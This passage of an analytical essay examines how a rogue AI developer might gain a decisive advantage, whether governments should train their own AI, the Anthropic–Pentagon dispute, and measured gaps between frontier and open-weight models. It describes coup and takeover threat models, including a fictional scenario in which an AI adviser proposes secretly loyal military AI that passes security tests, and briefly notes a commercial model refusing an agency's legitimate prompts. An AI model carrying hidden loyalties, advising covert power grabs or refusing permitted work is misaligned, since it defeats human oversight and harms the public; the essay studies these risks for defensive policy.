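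His evidence is military history. He borrows the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. He adds that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. From this he concludes that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress runs 10 times faster, the same advantage should take 3 years to build, and if it runs 100 times faster, 0.3 years, or about four months.

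A project could get that far ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's model, each project uses all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public discoveries, and the leader has 50 secrets while the runner-up has 30. The leader then has 1,050 discoveries to work with, more than any other project, even though the rest of the world combined may produce far more than it does. That small advantage makes the leader's research slightly faster, so its store of secrets grows faster too.

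Secrets leak, but Kokotajlo doubts that spying would accelerate as much as research would, because the people and institutions doing the spying would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, which he attributes to whole economies being much leakier than AI projects. He also expected investors to support a secretive project for years, as Google's parent company supported DeepMind through heavy losses.

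In his illustrative scenario, the leading project's one-year lead narrows to six months, which he equates with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. His own multipliers give 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, and a four-month lead would require progress 90 times faster. His argument therefore supports the claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive only near the top of his assumed range.

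### The mistake he found

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of the argument. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 10 more ideas than its competitor and both gain one idea a month, mostly from public research, so it is 10 months ahead. If public research then speeds up tenfold, both gain 10 ideas a month, and the same 10 ideas give the project a lead of only one month. To stay 10 months ahead, it would need 100 secret ideas.

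He compares the projects to two identical cars entering a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The four-month lead in the worked example works the same way if the follower repeats the leader's acceleration. Public research acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90% of the acceleration comes from that wind, the distance still grows slightly, but the time between the cars shrinks dramatically.

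The correction weakens Kokotajlo's argument more than Forethought's. In Forethought's scenario, progress comes mainly from a company's own AI systems, whose discoveries need not reach anyone else. The result then depends on how much of its progress the leader makes itself. Kokotajlo's personal judgement was still that a corporation doing 30% of strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

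A commenter on the review asked whether the lead in ideas might matter more than the lead in time. Kokotajlo conceded that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". The lead in ideas seems the better measure for a state facing a rogue lab, because the lab's 10 extra ideas might include a way into the army's computers, which would still work after the lead in time had shrunk from 10 months to one.

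Another commenter pointed out that different projects would make quick gains in different abilities at different times. Kokotajlo thought these differences might average out if a takeover required many abilities. They would matter more if one ability, such as hacking, were enough. A state whose AI matched the rogue lab's on average could then still be defenceless against that ability.

### Companies, countries and money

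Kokotajlo's historical examples involve countries, which already have factories, taxes and armies. A company 30 years ahead in software would still need somebody to build its weapons. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a corporation could.

Kokotajlo answered that he had never imagined a corporation fighting the US government, but rather taking it over through lobbying and activism, helped by its technology and perhaps some underhand methods. Similarly, in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he thinks control of about 10% of a military could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which holds that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. A rogue lab with a modest lead might gain that much control long before it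 could defeat an army.

Critics of the 2019 post also questioned how a secretive project would fund itself. A company that sells its inventions can spend the income on more research. In a very fast-growing economy, a company that keeps everything to itself would fall behind, and investors who could support it one year might be relatively poor the next. But a company can make money from an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A rogue lab could therefore earn money from weaker models while keeping its best ones secret.

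Kokotajlo had also considered whether the remaining projects could unite against the leader. He thought AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people who talk face to face, which would make uniting harder than a trade embargo. A broad coalition would also struggle to keep its discoveries from the leader. Christiano disagreed about the importance of such people and expected a coalition to look much like the ordinary world economy, with companies trading technology and outgrowing anyone who refused to take part.

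In reply to the objection about money, Kokotajlo suggested that a government could fund a secretive project by taxing the whole economy. Its funding would then grow with everyone else's income, even if the project never sold anything.

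## The case for a government's own AI, and the objections to it

A tax-funded project of the kind Kokotajlo suggested would give the government its own AI, which no company could withdraw. Rival labs may merge or stay out of the conflict, and open-weight developers may stop publishing their models, but the government's AI would still be running if a rogue developer moved against the state.

### What a state could bring to AI

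The US Department of Energy oversees national laboratories that have their own supercomputers, such as Frontier at Oak Ridge, and scientists who know how to program them. No AI company could switch these machines off. A state can also requisition chips and electricity, which a company has to buy. In the United States, the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its chip orders ahead of a lab's, and federal law lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run in an emergency.

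In February 2026 the US government threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without those limits, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He excluded Anthropic from military systems instead. A compulsory order would give the state whatever models a company already has, but engineers who object to the order might do poor work on the next model.

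Governments also hold data that companies lack. Barnett Koven, who works on AI and data at the contractor Accenture Federal Services, told ChinaTalk in an interview sponsored by his employer that commercial models learn from the open internet, while agencies hold sensitive data that is usually unavailable for training. The State Department alone sends about 3,000 cables a day between Washington and its posts abroad. Years ago, half a dozen people needed six months to build software that extracted information from such cables, and Koven thinks two people with today's tools could do it in weeks. This example supports government control over where a model runs, but a state may not need to train the model itself, because it can let a commercial one read classified files on a secure computer.

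The stronger reason for a state to train its own model is that it would have all the training data, so it could look for secret loyalties more thoroughly. Forethought worries that outside auditors will miss secret loyalties because companies give them too little access to a model's internals or training data. It also suggests that building in a secret loyalty might require a very particular kind of training, which anyone who could read the data would easily notice.

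### Four kinds of government AI

People use "government AI" for four quite different arrangements, and only some of them give the state AI that a company cannot withdraw.

| Arrangement | What the supplier could still do | What the state must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial model bought as a service | End access, change the model or block requests | A contract and a network connection |
| Commercial weights on government-controlled systems | Withhold later versions | Secure hardware, and staff to run the model |
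| Open-weight model that the state runs | Stop publishing later versions | Hardware, staff and its own safety tests |
| Model that the state trains | Nothing, unless it supplied the chips, the data centre or AI that helped with the training | All of the above, plus researchers, training data and far more computation |

An agency that buys an AI service depends on its supplier, even a friendly one. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest malice or negligence. A hostile supplier could have left the refusals in place.

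A government can own the computer and still depend on a company for the AI. Researchers at Oak Ridge connected the Frontier supercomputer to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates variations of existing code for people to test. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, says in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that this shortened work that could take months or years to something like days. The laboratory used AlphaEvolve through an early-access programme, so it would probably lose those gains if Google ended the arrangement. Argonne, another national laboratory, has gone further toward independence. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes how it runs AI models on its own high-performance computers and offers them to researchers.

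A government can run an open-weight model without the developer's involvement, but the developer still controlled how the model was trained. Forethought lists foreign adversaries among those who might insert a secret loyalty, and Kimi-K3 comes from a Chinese company, Moonshot AI. An American agency that ran Kimi-K3 would be independent of every American lab, but it would have to check what Moonshot AI had put into the training.

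### Whether a supplier can change an installed model

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, produced unusually detailed evidence about commercial weights in government systems. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic did not run the models, but the Pentagon accessed them through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, so the weights were not quite on the government's own hardware.

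Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* reports that the Pentagon's lawyers argued Anthropic could disable its technology, or alter the model's behaviour in advance, if it felt that the military was crossing its red lines. Anthropic denied this. In an April filing, summarised in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, Anthropic could not see how it was used, had no technical means of controlling it and had no "kill switch". Its lawyer Kelly Dunbar told the appeals court that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

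By August the government had largely given up the claim about remote access. The federal district court in California found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" any back door into a deployed model. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic could enforce its ban on the two disputed uses only through the contract. If the department had ignored the ban, Anthropic would probably have had to learn of the violation from someone else and then go to court.

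On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the department could exclude Claude under a 2018 procurement law, a different statute from the one in the California case. The majority answered the kill-switch argument by considering future versions of Claude. It said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's own admission that it builds in restrictions to stop Claude from doing certain tasks. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil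 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two rulings are compatible on the technical question. A supplier may be unable to interfere with the copy a government already has but still control every later one. If the supplier stopped delivering updates, the installed model would fall a month behind for every month of ordinary progress, and much faster in a software intelligence explosion.

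A government can check whether anyone has tampered with its copy. Forethought recommends recording a *digital fingerprint* of the weights immediately after training and keeping it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered it. The check can't reveal a secret loyalty that was already there when the developer computed the code, so installed weights protect a state better against a supplier that turns hostile after delivery than against one that planned ahead.

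### The Genesis Mission

Calls for a much larger state effort began before that dispute. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project for AI, as did Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The name leaves much open, including whether the state would replace the companies, hire them or compete with them. Even the original Manhattan Project was not purely national. Forethought points out that the Quebec Agreement put a joint committee of American, British and Canadian representatives in charge of nuclear weapons development.

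The closest existing thing to a government's own AI is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024, since updated) describes it as combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI into one system. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the mission aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, puts national spending on research and development at $1 trillion a year and says the goal is to double what that money achieves.

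By the autumn of 2026 the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). They came from more than 5,000 proposals and cover fields including energy, health, space and national security. Teams usually keep ownership of what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

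About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The contributors include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*), so a rogue developer could well be one of them.

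A government under attack would therefore keep its supercomputers, its laboratory staff and the hundreds of scientific datasets that the Genesis teams have cleaned up for AI, but it could immediately lose the donated computing credits and model access. Genesis also has a programme called ModCon, which links the laboratories with companies and universities to develop AI for science. Its first resources, guidance and workflows for users of AI coding tools, help scientists work with models that others have built.

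### Models that governments have trained

No government has announced a general-purpose model near the frontier. One could exist in secret, but making it would take a great many chips and people. Gil's accounts of the first year of Genesis describe projects, datasets and partners, but don't mention a government frontier model or any computation spent on training one.

Some countries without a frontier lab have trained general-purpose models with public money. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, after about 7 million chip-hours of training on chips rented from Amazon, up to 4,096 at once. The institute could run the finished model anywhere, but Amazon could have stopped the training. Switzerland avoided that dependence with Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained on a Swiss public machine and released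 in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi-K3, the largest open-weight model. Parameter counts are a crude guide to ability, but the difference gives some idea of how far a small country's public project is behind that model.

Countries like these have fewer ways to respond to a rogue developer abroad. They can't compel a foreign company, send police into its data centres or put their own chip orders ahead of the company's. But they may still have to defend themselves. Forethought argues that people who seized power in the leading AI country could eventually control the rest of the world, for example by developing new weapons or stopping other countries from building powerful AI.

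For a small state, the cheapest protection is probably a stock of chips on its own soil and copies of the best open-weight models. It would then depend on others being willing to publish their models, which gives it a reason to share the cost of a project with allies. Forethought favours supporting frontier AI development and the computing hardware supply chain in several countries, because this would spread decisions about AI among them.

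### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the name doesn't mean that the group will build superintelligent systems. The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on what responsibility the federal government should have for it, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Counting from the announcement on 4 October, the report would be due around 1 February 2027.

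The force coordinates and advises. According to the Hindustan Times, it will work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department and other agencies on topics including cyber security, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. Training a government model is not among its reported tasks. Its reported charter does include considering whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty might help against a rogue lab by shortening *D*, the time until the state detects a coup attempt, though a chief executive planning a coup would have little reason to obey it.

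Critics doubt that the force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said it had no durable strategy backed by Congress. The administration has so far preferred voluntary measures such as outside safety audits and stronger internal controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that the people at the labs had to accept responsibility.

### Cost, talent and delay

Even Genesis, which is much less ambitious than a frontier lab, has had trouble getting money. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft allowed at most about $468 million for work related to Genesis across three of the department's offices. Meanwhile, the department was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited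 by funding". He also rebutted reports that his office was diverting other research money to it.

The Senate's figure for one year is less than half the price of a single large training run, if the estimate Forethought cites for the start of 2027 is right. If a frontier run costs $1 billion in 2027 and the price keeps rising 2.5-fold a year, a state keeping up would pay $2.5 billion in 2028, $6.25 billion in 2029 and about $15.6 billion in 2030. The four-year total would be about $25 billion, before paying for staff or failed experiments. The United States could afford this, but most countries could not.

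It would be far cheaper to match an older model, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year. Matching the 2027 model in 2029 would cost about $111 million if computing prices stayed the same. Whether a model two years behind the frontier would be useful depends on how fast the frontier is moving and what the state needs the model to do.

A public project would also have to hire from the same small pool of researchers as the companies, usually at lower pay. If it recruited mainly from the second-best lab, the state would weaken one counterweight to build another. Koven has noticed that some of the keenest users of AI in government came from industry, where they had seen what the tools could do. But some of his law-enforcement clients hold back because they worry that AI might expose sensitive information or that a court might give less weight to evidence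 found with it.

Security vetting adds to the delay. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work, and a state project that brought in outside specialists would probably face similar checks. Protecting classified AI systems is a further problem, because the cost of defending them grows exponentially while attackers' costs grow only linearly, according to Koven's interview with ChinaTalk.

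Starting to train a model after an attempt has begun is therefore hopeless. In the earlier hypothetical example, the state detects the attempt after five months and has until month 12 to stop it, so a new project would have seven months to find chips, hire staff, prepare data, train a model and test it. State-trained AI can serve as a counterweight only if the state pays for it during years when nothing seems wrong. Installed commercial weights and open-weight models need much less preparation, so a government could hold them in reserve while its own project caught up.

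### When one state project replaces its rivals

Forethought's main objection is that a government project might absorb the companies' work. This would remove the rivals that could check a rogue developer and give officials the power people feared company leaders would seize.

Its fictional 2030 scenario, Project Prometheus, shows how this might happen. Dr Nathan Reeves directs a single US AI project and has very broad authority. Once the project's AI can improve itself, he gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making the military's AI systems secretly loyal to him. He does so, and the systems pass rigorous security tests. The armed forces put them in drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate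 a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves, who doesn't start out plotting, acts because he distrusts the generals. By then, no human colleagues are left who might refuse to help. An elected leader could also misuse a central project. In another of Forethought's stories, a president and a few officials keep the best hacking AI for themselves. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks into the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

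Forethought gives several reasons why a single project makes such outcomes more likely. Only the project would understand secret loyalties well enough to audit its systems, and the AI doing the audit might be disloyal too. With no competitors for customers, the project would have less reason to share its best models. Any flaw in its AI would also be present throughout the government and the armed forces.

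These reasons apply to a government project that replaces the other developers. A government that trained its own model while several companies stayed at the frontier would add a developer, and the companies' AI could still be used to inspect the state's. In practice, though, a state that used its legal powers to put its own chip orders first might leave the smaller labs without enough computing power to keep up, and so end up with a central project that nobody had voted for.

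Some people also defend centralisation because they worry less about coups than about races between developers, in which each company cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. Forethought accepts that a single project could reduce this pressure, spend more on safety and better guard its weights against foreign spies or AI systems that tried to copy themselves out. It cites a paper by Davidson and Hadshar on whether there should be only one Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One Western project would end the race among Western companies, but it would still be competing with China's developers. Better security would also make it harder for anyone else to get a comparable model. Forethought calls the balance complex and concludes that the risk of coups counts against centralising.

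If a government centralised AI development anyway, Forethought would want it to work with private companies rather than nationalise them, and to let several organisations adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the work. The legislature might have to approve the director's appointment and the most dangerous decisions. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. This last rule would have hindered Reeves most, because he needed to get rid of the human researchers. Letting other organisations sell the models would have hindered him less, since their versions would all have come from the same disloyal system.

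Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It thinks some would be harder to remove, especially those that no single side can change alone, and it wants contracts between companies and governments to let either side veto particularly dangerous projects or uses. A state that trains its own model has no company to sign such a contract with. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused two uses of Claude that it considered unsafe, and the Pentagon dropped the company. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. The replacement could still refuse and lose the contract, but if the Pentagon trained its own model, no supplier would be in a position to refuse a use of it.

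## How far apart the leading labs and open models have been

A state without a frontier model would have to turn to a competing lab or to an open-weight model. Its disadvantage would depend on how far that model trailed the rogue developer's. From 2023 to mid-2026, OpenAI and its closest competitor were usually a few weeks to three months apart on public tests. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag range from two to ten months, largely because researchers use different tests and calculate the lag differently.

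### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for AI models. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that models can be compared over longer periods. The index uses results from models that took more than one benchmark to work out how hard each benchmark is.

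The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Two pupils who sat different exams can be compared if enough other pupils sat both, because their results show which exam was harder. The ECI treats models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams.

Each model has one number, its capability *C*, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty *D*, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope *s*, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

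**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))**

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, a model at 160 about 73% and a model at 140 about 27%. With a slope of 0.3, the same three models would score 50%, 95% and 5%, so the benchmark would separate models near 150 very well but be almost useless for measuring models far above or below it. Epoch AI knows only the scores, and uses a statistical model to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together reproduce them best.

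The size of a point on the index is a convention. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions fix the size of each step, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 85 to 100. A model at 160 is therefore not "10 points smarter" than one at 150 in any physical sense. Measuring the gap in time is safer, because finding when the frontier passed a follower's score only requires the models to be in the right order.

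A single number also hides differences between skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tests a version of the index that measures four abilities separately, partly because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. Hacking is a particular concern here. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, its separate cyber index includes cybersecurity benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so a state could not judge a rival model's hacking ability from its general score.

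The index may still help warn of a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, argues that a common scale makes it possible to detect such an acceleration, including one caused by AI that automates AI research. The index can detect this only in models that someone has tested.

### Turning points into months

One way to convert a score gap into time is to divide it by the frontier's rate of improvement, which has been about 14 to 15 points a year since the spring of 2024. Another is to find when the frontier was last at the follower's level.

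The two methods agree well for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 152.7 and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.3. At 15 points a year, the 8.6-point gap equals 6.9 months. The frontier passed 152.7 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, also 6.9 months before GLM-5.2 came out.

Methods of measuring the gap agree less well when progress comes in jumps, because a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 was 4.4 months behind when counting from the frontier model just above it, and 5.3 months behind when counting from the one just below. Straight lines fitted through all the leading American and Chinese models gave 6.1 months. Fitted lines smooth out lucky release dates, but they would miss a real break in the trend.

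By extending the same trend lines, scaling01 estimated that China as a whole would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 11 months after that model's launch, with a range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The forecast for Moonshot AI alone was shorter, about eight and a half months, because the company is improving faster than the Chinese average. The range for China is wide because the forecast assumes that trends from a few model releases will hold for most of another year.

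### Who has led, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, followed by OpenAI's o1-mini at 96 days and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI.

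A government would care about the gap between companies, which these figures understate because OpenAI often replaced its own leading model. The table lists the leading models from August 2025, based on the institute's scores and release dates. The last column gives the time until a different company released a model that scored at least as high.

| Leading model | Took the lead | Days on top | When another company matched its score |
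|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 61 | After 103 days (Google's Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 42 | After 42 days (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 23 | After 23 days (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 56 | After 56 days (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 28 | After 70 days (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7) |
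| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 49 | After 84 days (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Still leading in June | Not by June (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points short after 47 days) |

OpenAI held the top score for all but 23 days of this period. Competitors took a median of nine weeks to match a leading model, and three and a half months at the longest. These figures record how long it took to catch up after a model took the lead, so they come close to what a state would need to know about *L*, the wait for a good enough model. However, they only cover a time when several companies were racing and nobody had yet automated AI research.

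Small differences in score matter less than they appear to in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex and scored 0.3 points lower, which is well within the margin of error, so the two can reasonably be considered tied. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

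The distance to the frontier varies much more among the other companies. This is where each stood at the end of June 2026, with the gap in points converted to time at 15 points a year.

| Company | Best-scoring model | ECI | Points behind | Approximate months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
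| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 9.9 |

If either OpenAI or Anthropic had gone rogue that month, the other would have had a public model of about the same general ability. If a state could use neither, perhaps because one was the rogue developer and the other refused to help, the next-best model would have been about five months behind. The xAI model scored below the best models of four Chinese companies, so counting American labs is a poor way to estimate how many strong counterweights exist.

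The order of the companies is more reliable than the distances between them. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new benchmark results arrive, and old scores shift a little each time. In its May data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, a gap of 2.7 points. A few weeks later the gap was 6.2 points, though neither model had changed. At a rate of progress of 15 points a year, Google had gone from about two months behind OpenAI to about five. The confidence intervals are also wide, and in June the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro ran from 152.5 to 163.0.

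### Why Epoch AI's four months could also be six

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were an average of three months behind the leading models between January 2023 and October 2025. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average lag was four months. The average difference in score over those five months was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

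At 14 to 15 points a year, however, an 8-point gap equals 6.4 to 6.9 months, not four. The confidence interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to a range from about five and a half months to more than nine.

The disagreement comes from a generous rule about ties. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and looks for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates both models' scores. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, even if it loses in the rest.

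Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the rule can matter. It scored 151.6 in the May data. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score on 18 November 2025, so by a strict comparison Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the frontier at its release. If the resampled scores couldn't separate it from GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 and led until 5 February 2026, the measured lag would fall to about two and a half months.

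If an open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with, the institute's average lag would rise from four months to six, much closer to the figure based on points. For a state, six months seems the better estimate of how far the best open-weight model probably trailed, and four months seems to be the shortest lag consistent with the data.

### Private tests double the gap

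*How far behind are open models?*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that open models trail the leading labs by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones. It uses eight private benchmarks, whose operators try to keep the questions secret, and nine public ones, whose questions anyone can download.

The study sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measures the time from when a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) first crosses it to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The result is based on about 110 such measurements.

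This method gives longer gaps than Epoch AI's for a reason unrelated to privacy. When a new open-weight model passes several thresholds at once, the study counts the lower ones too, and closed models may have passed those long before. One commenter objected that Kimi K2.5 appeared to be ten months behind on one measurement, when it would have been fairer to compare it with better closed models from more recent months. The reply was that the model was less than ten months behind, but had closed a gap that had been open for about ten months. The method allows a fair comparison between today's gaps and those of past years, but the average will be longer than the distance between the best open-weight model and the frontier on a typical day.

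That doesn't explain the difference between private and public tests, because the study measured both in the same way. The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them to public benchmarks or fail to remove the answers from their training data. Epoch AI lists the same problem as a reason its own estimate may be too low.

Some biases run the other way, and the study is frank about them:

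- People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can make a model look worse than it is.
- OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems, which could inflate its scores.
- Closed models are tested more often, so one of them is more likely to cross a threshold by luck.

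CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, checked for hosting problems when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 by running the model on chips it had rented and reproducing one of the developer's published results. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, including its own unpublished software test. It chose the benchmarks in advance so that the results couldn't influence the selection. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek had selected, the model matched American models that were about two months old.

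The size of the gap depended on the test. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The scores were 44% and 78% on CAISI's unpublished software test, and 46% and 79% on a semi-private set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. CAISI combined all the tests using a method related to ECI and estimated that GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93% chance.

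A rogue lab would confront its opponents with problems that no benchmark contains, such as unfamiliar malware or a model with a hidden purpose. The private results are the better guide to how models would handle such problems, and they suggest that a state relying on open-weight models in 2026 should have planned for a gap closer to eight months than four.

### The argument that open models have nearly caught up

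Other measurements give much smaller gaps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out 2.2 months after the first closed model with an equal score, the shortest lag on record for a leading open-weight model. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. The longest lag, in December 2024, was 9.8 months.

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag vary widely, from 2.2 months on this index to about eight by CAISI's tests and eight and a half by the ECI if the model must strictly match the leader. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, reports in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that DeepSeek's own technical paper put the model roughly three to six months behind the frontier.

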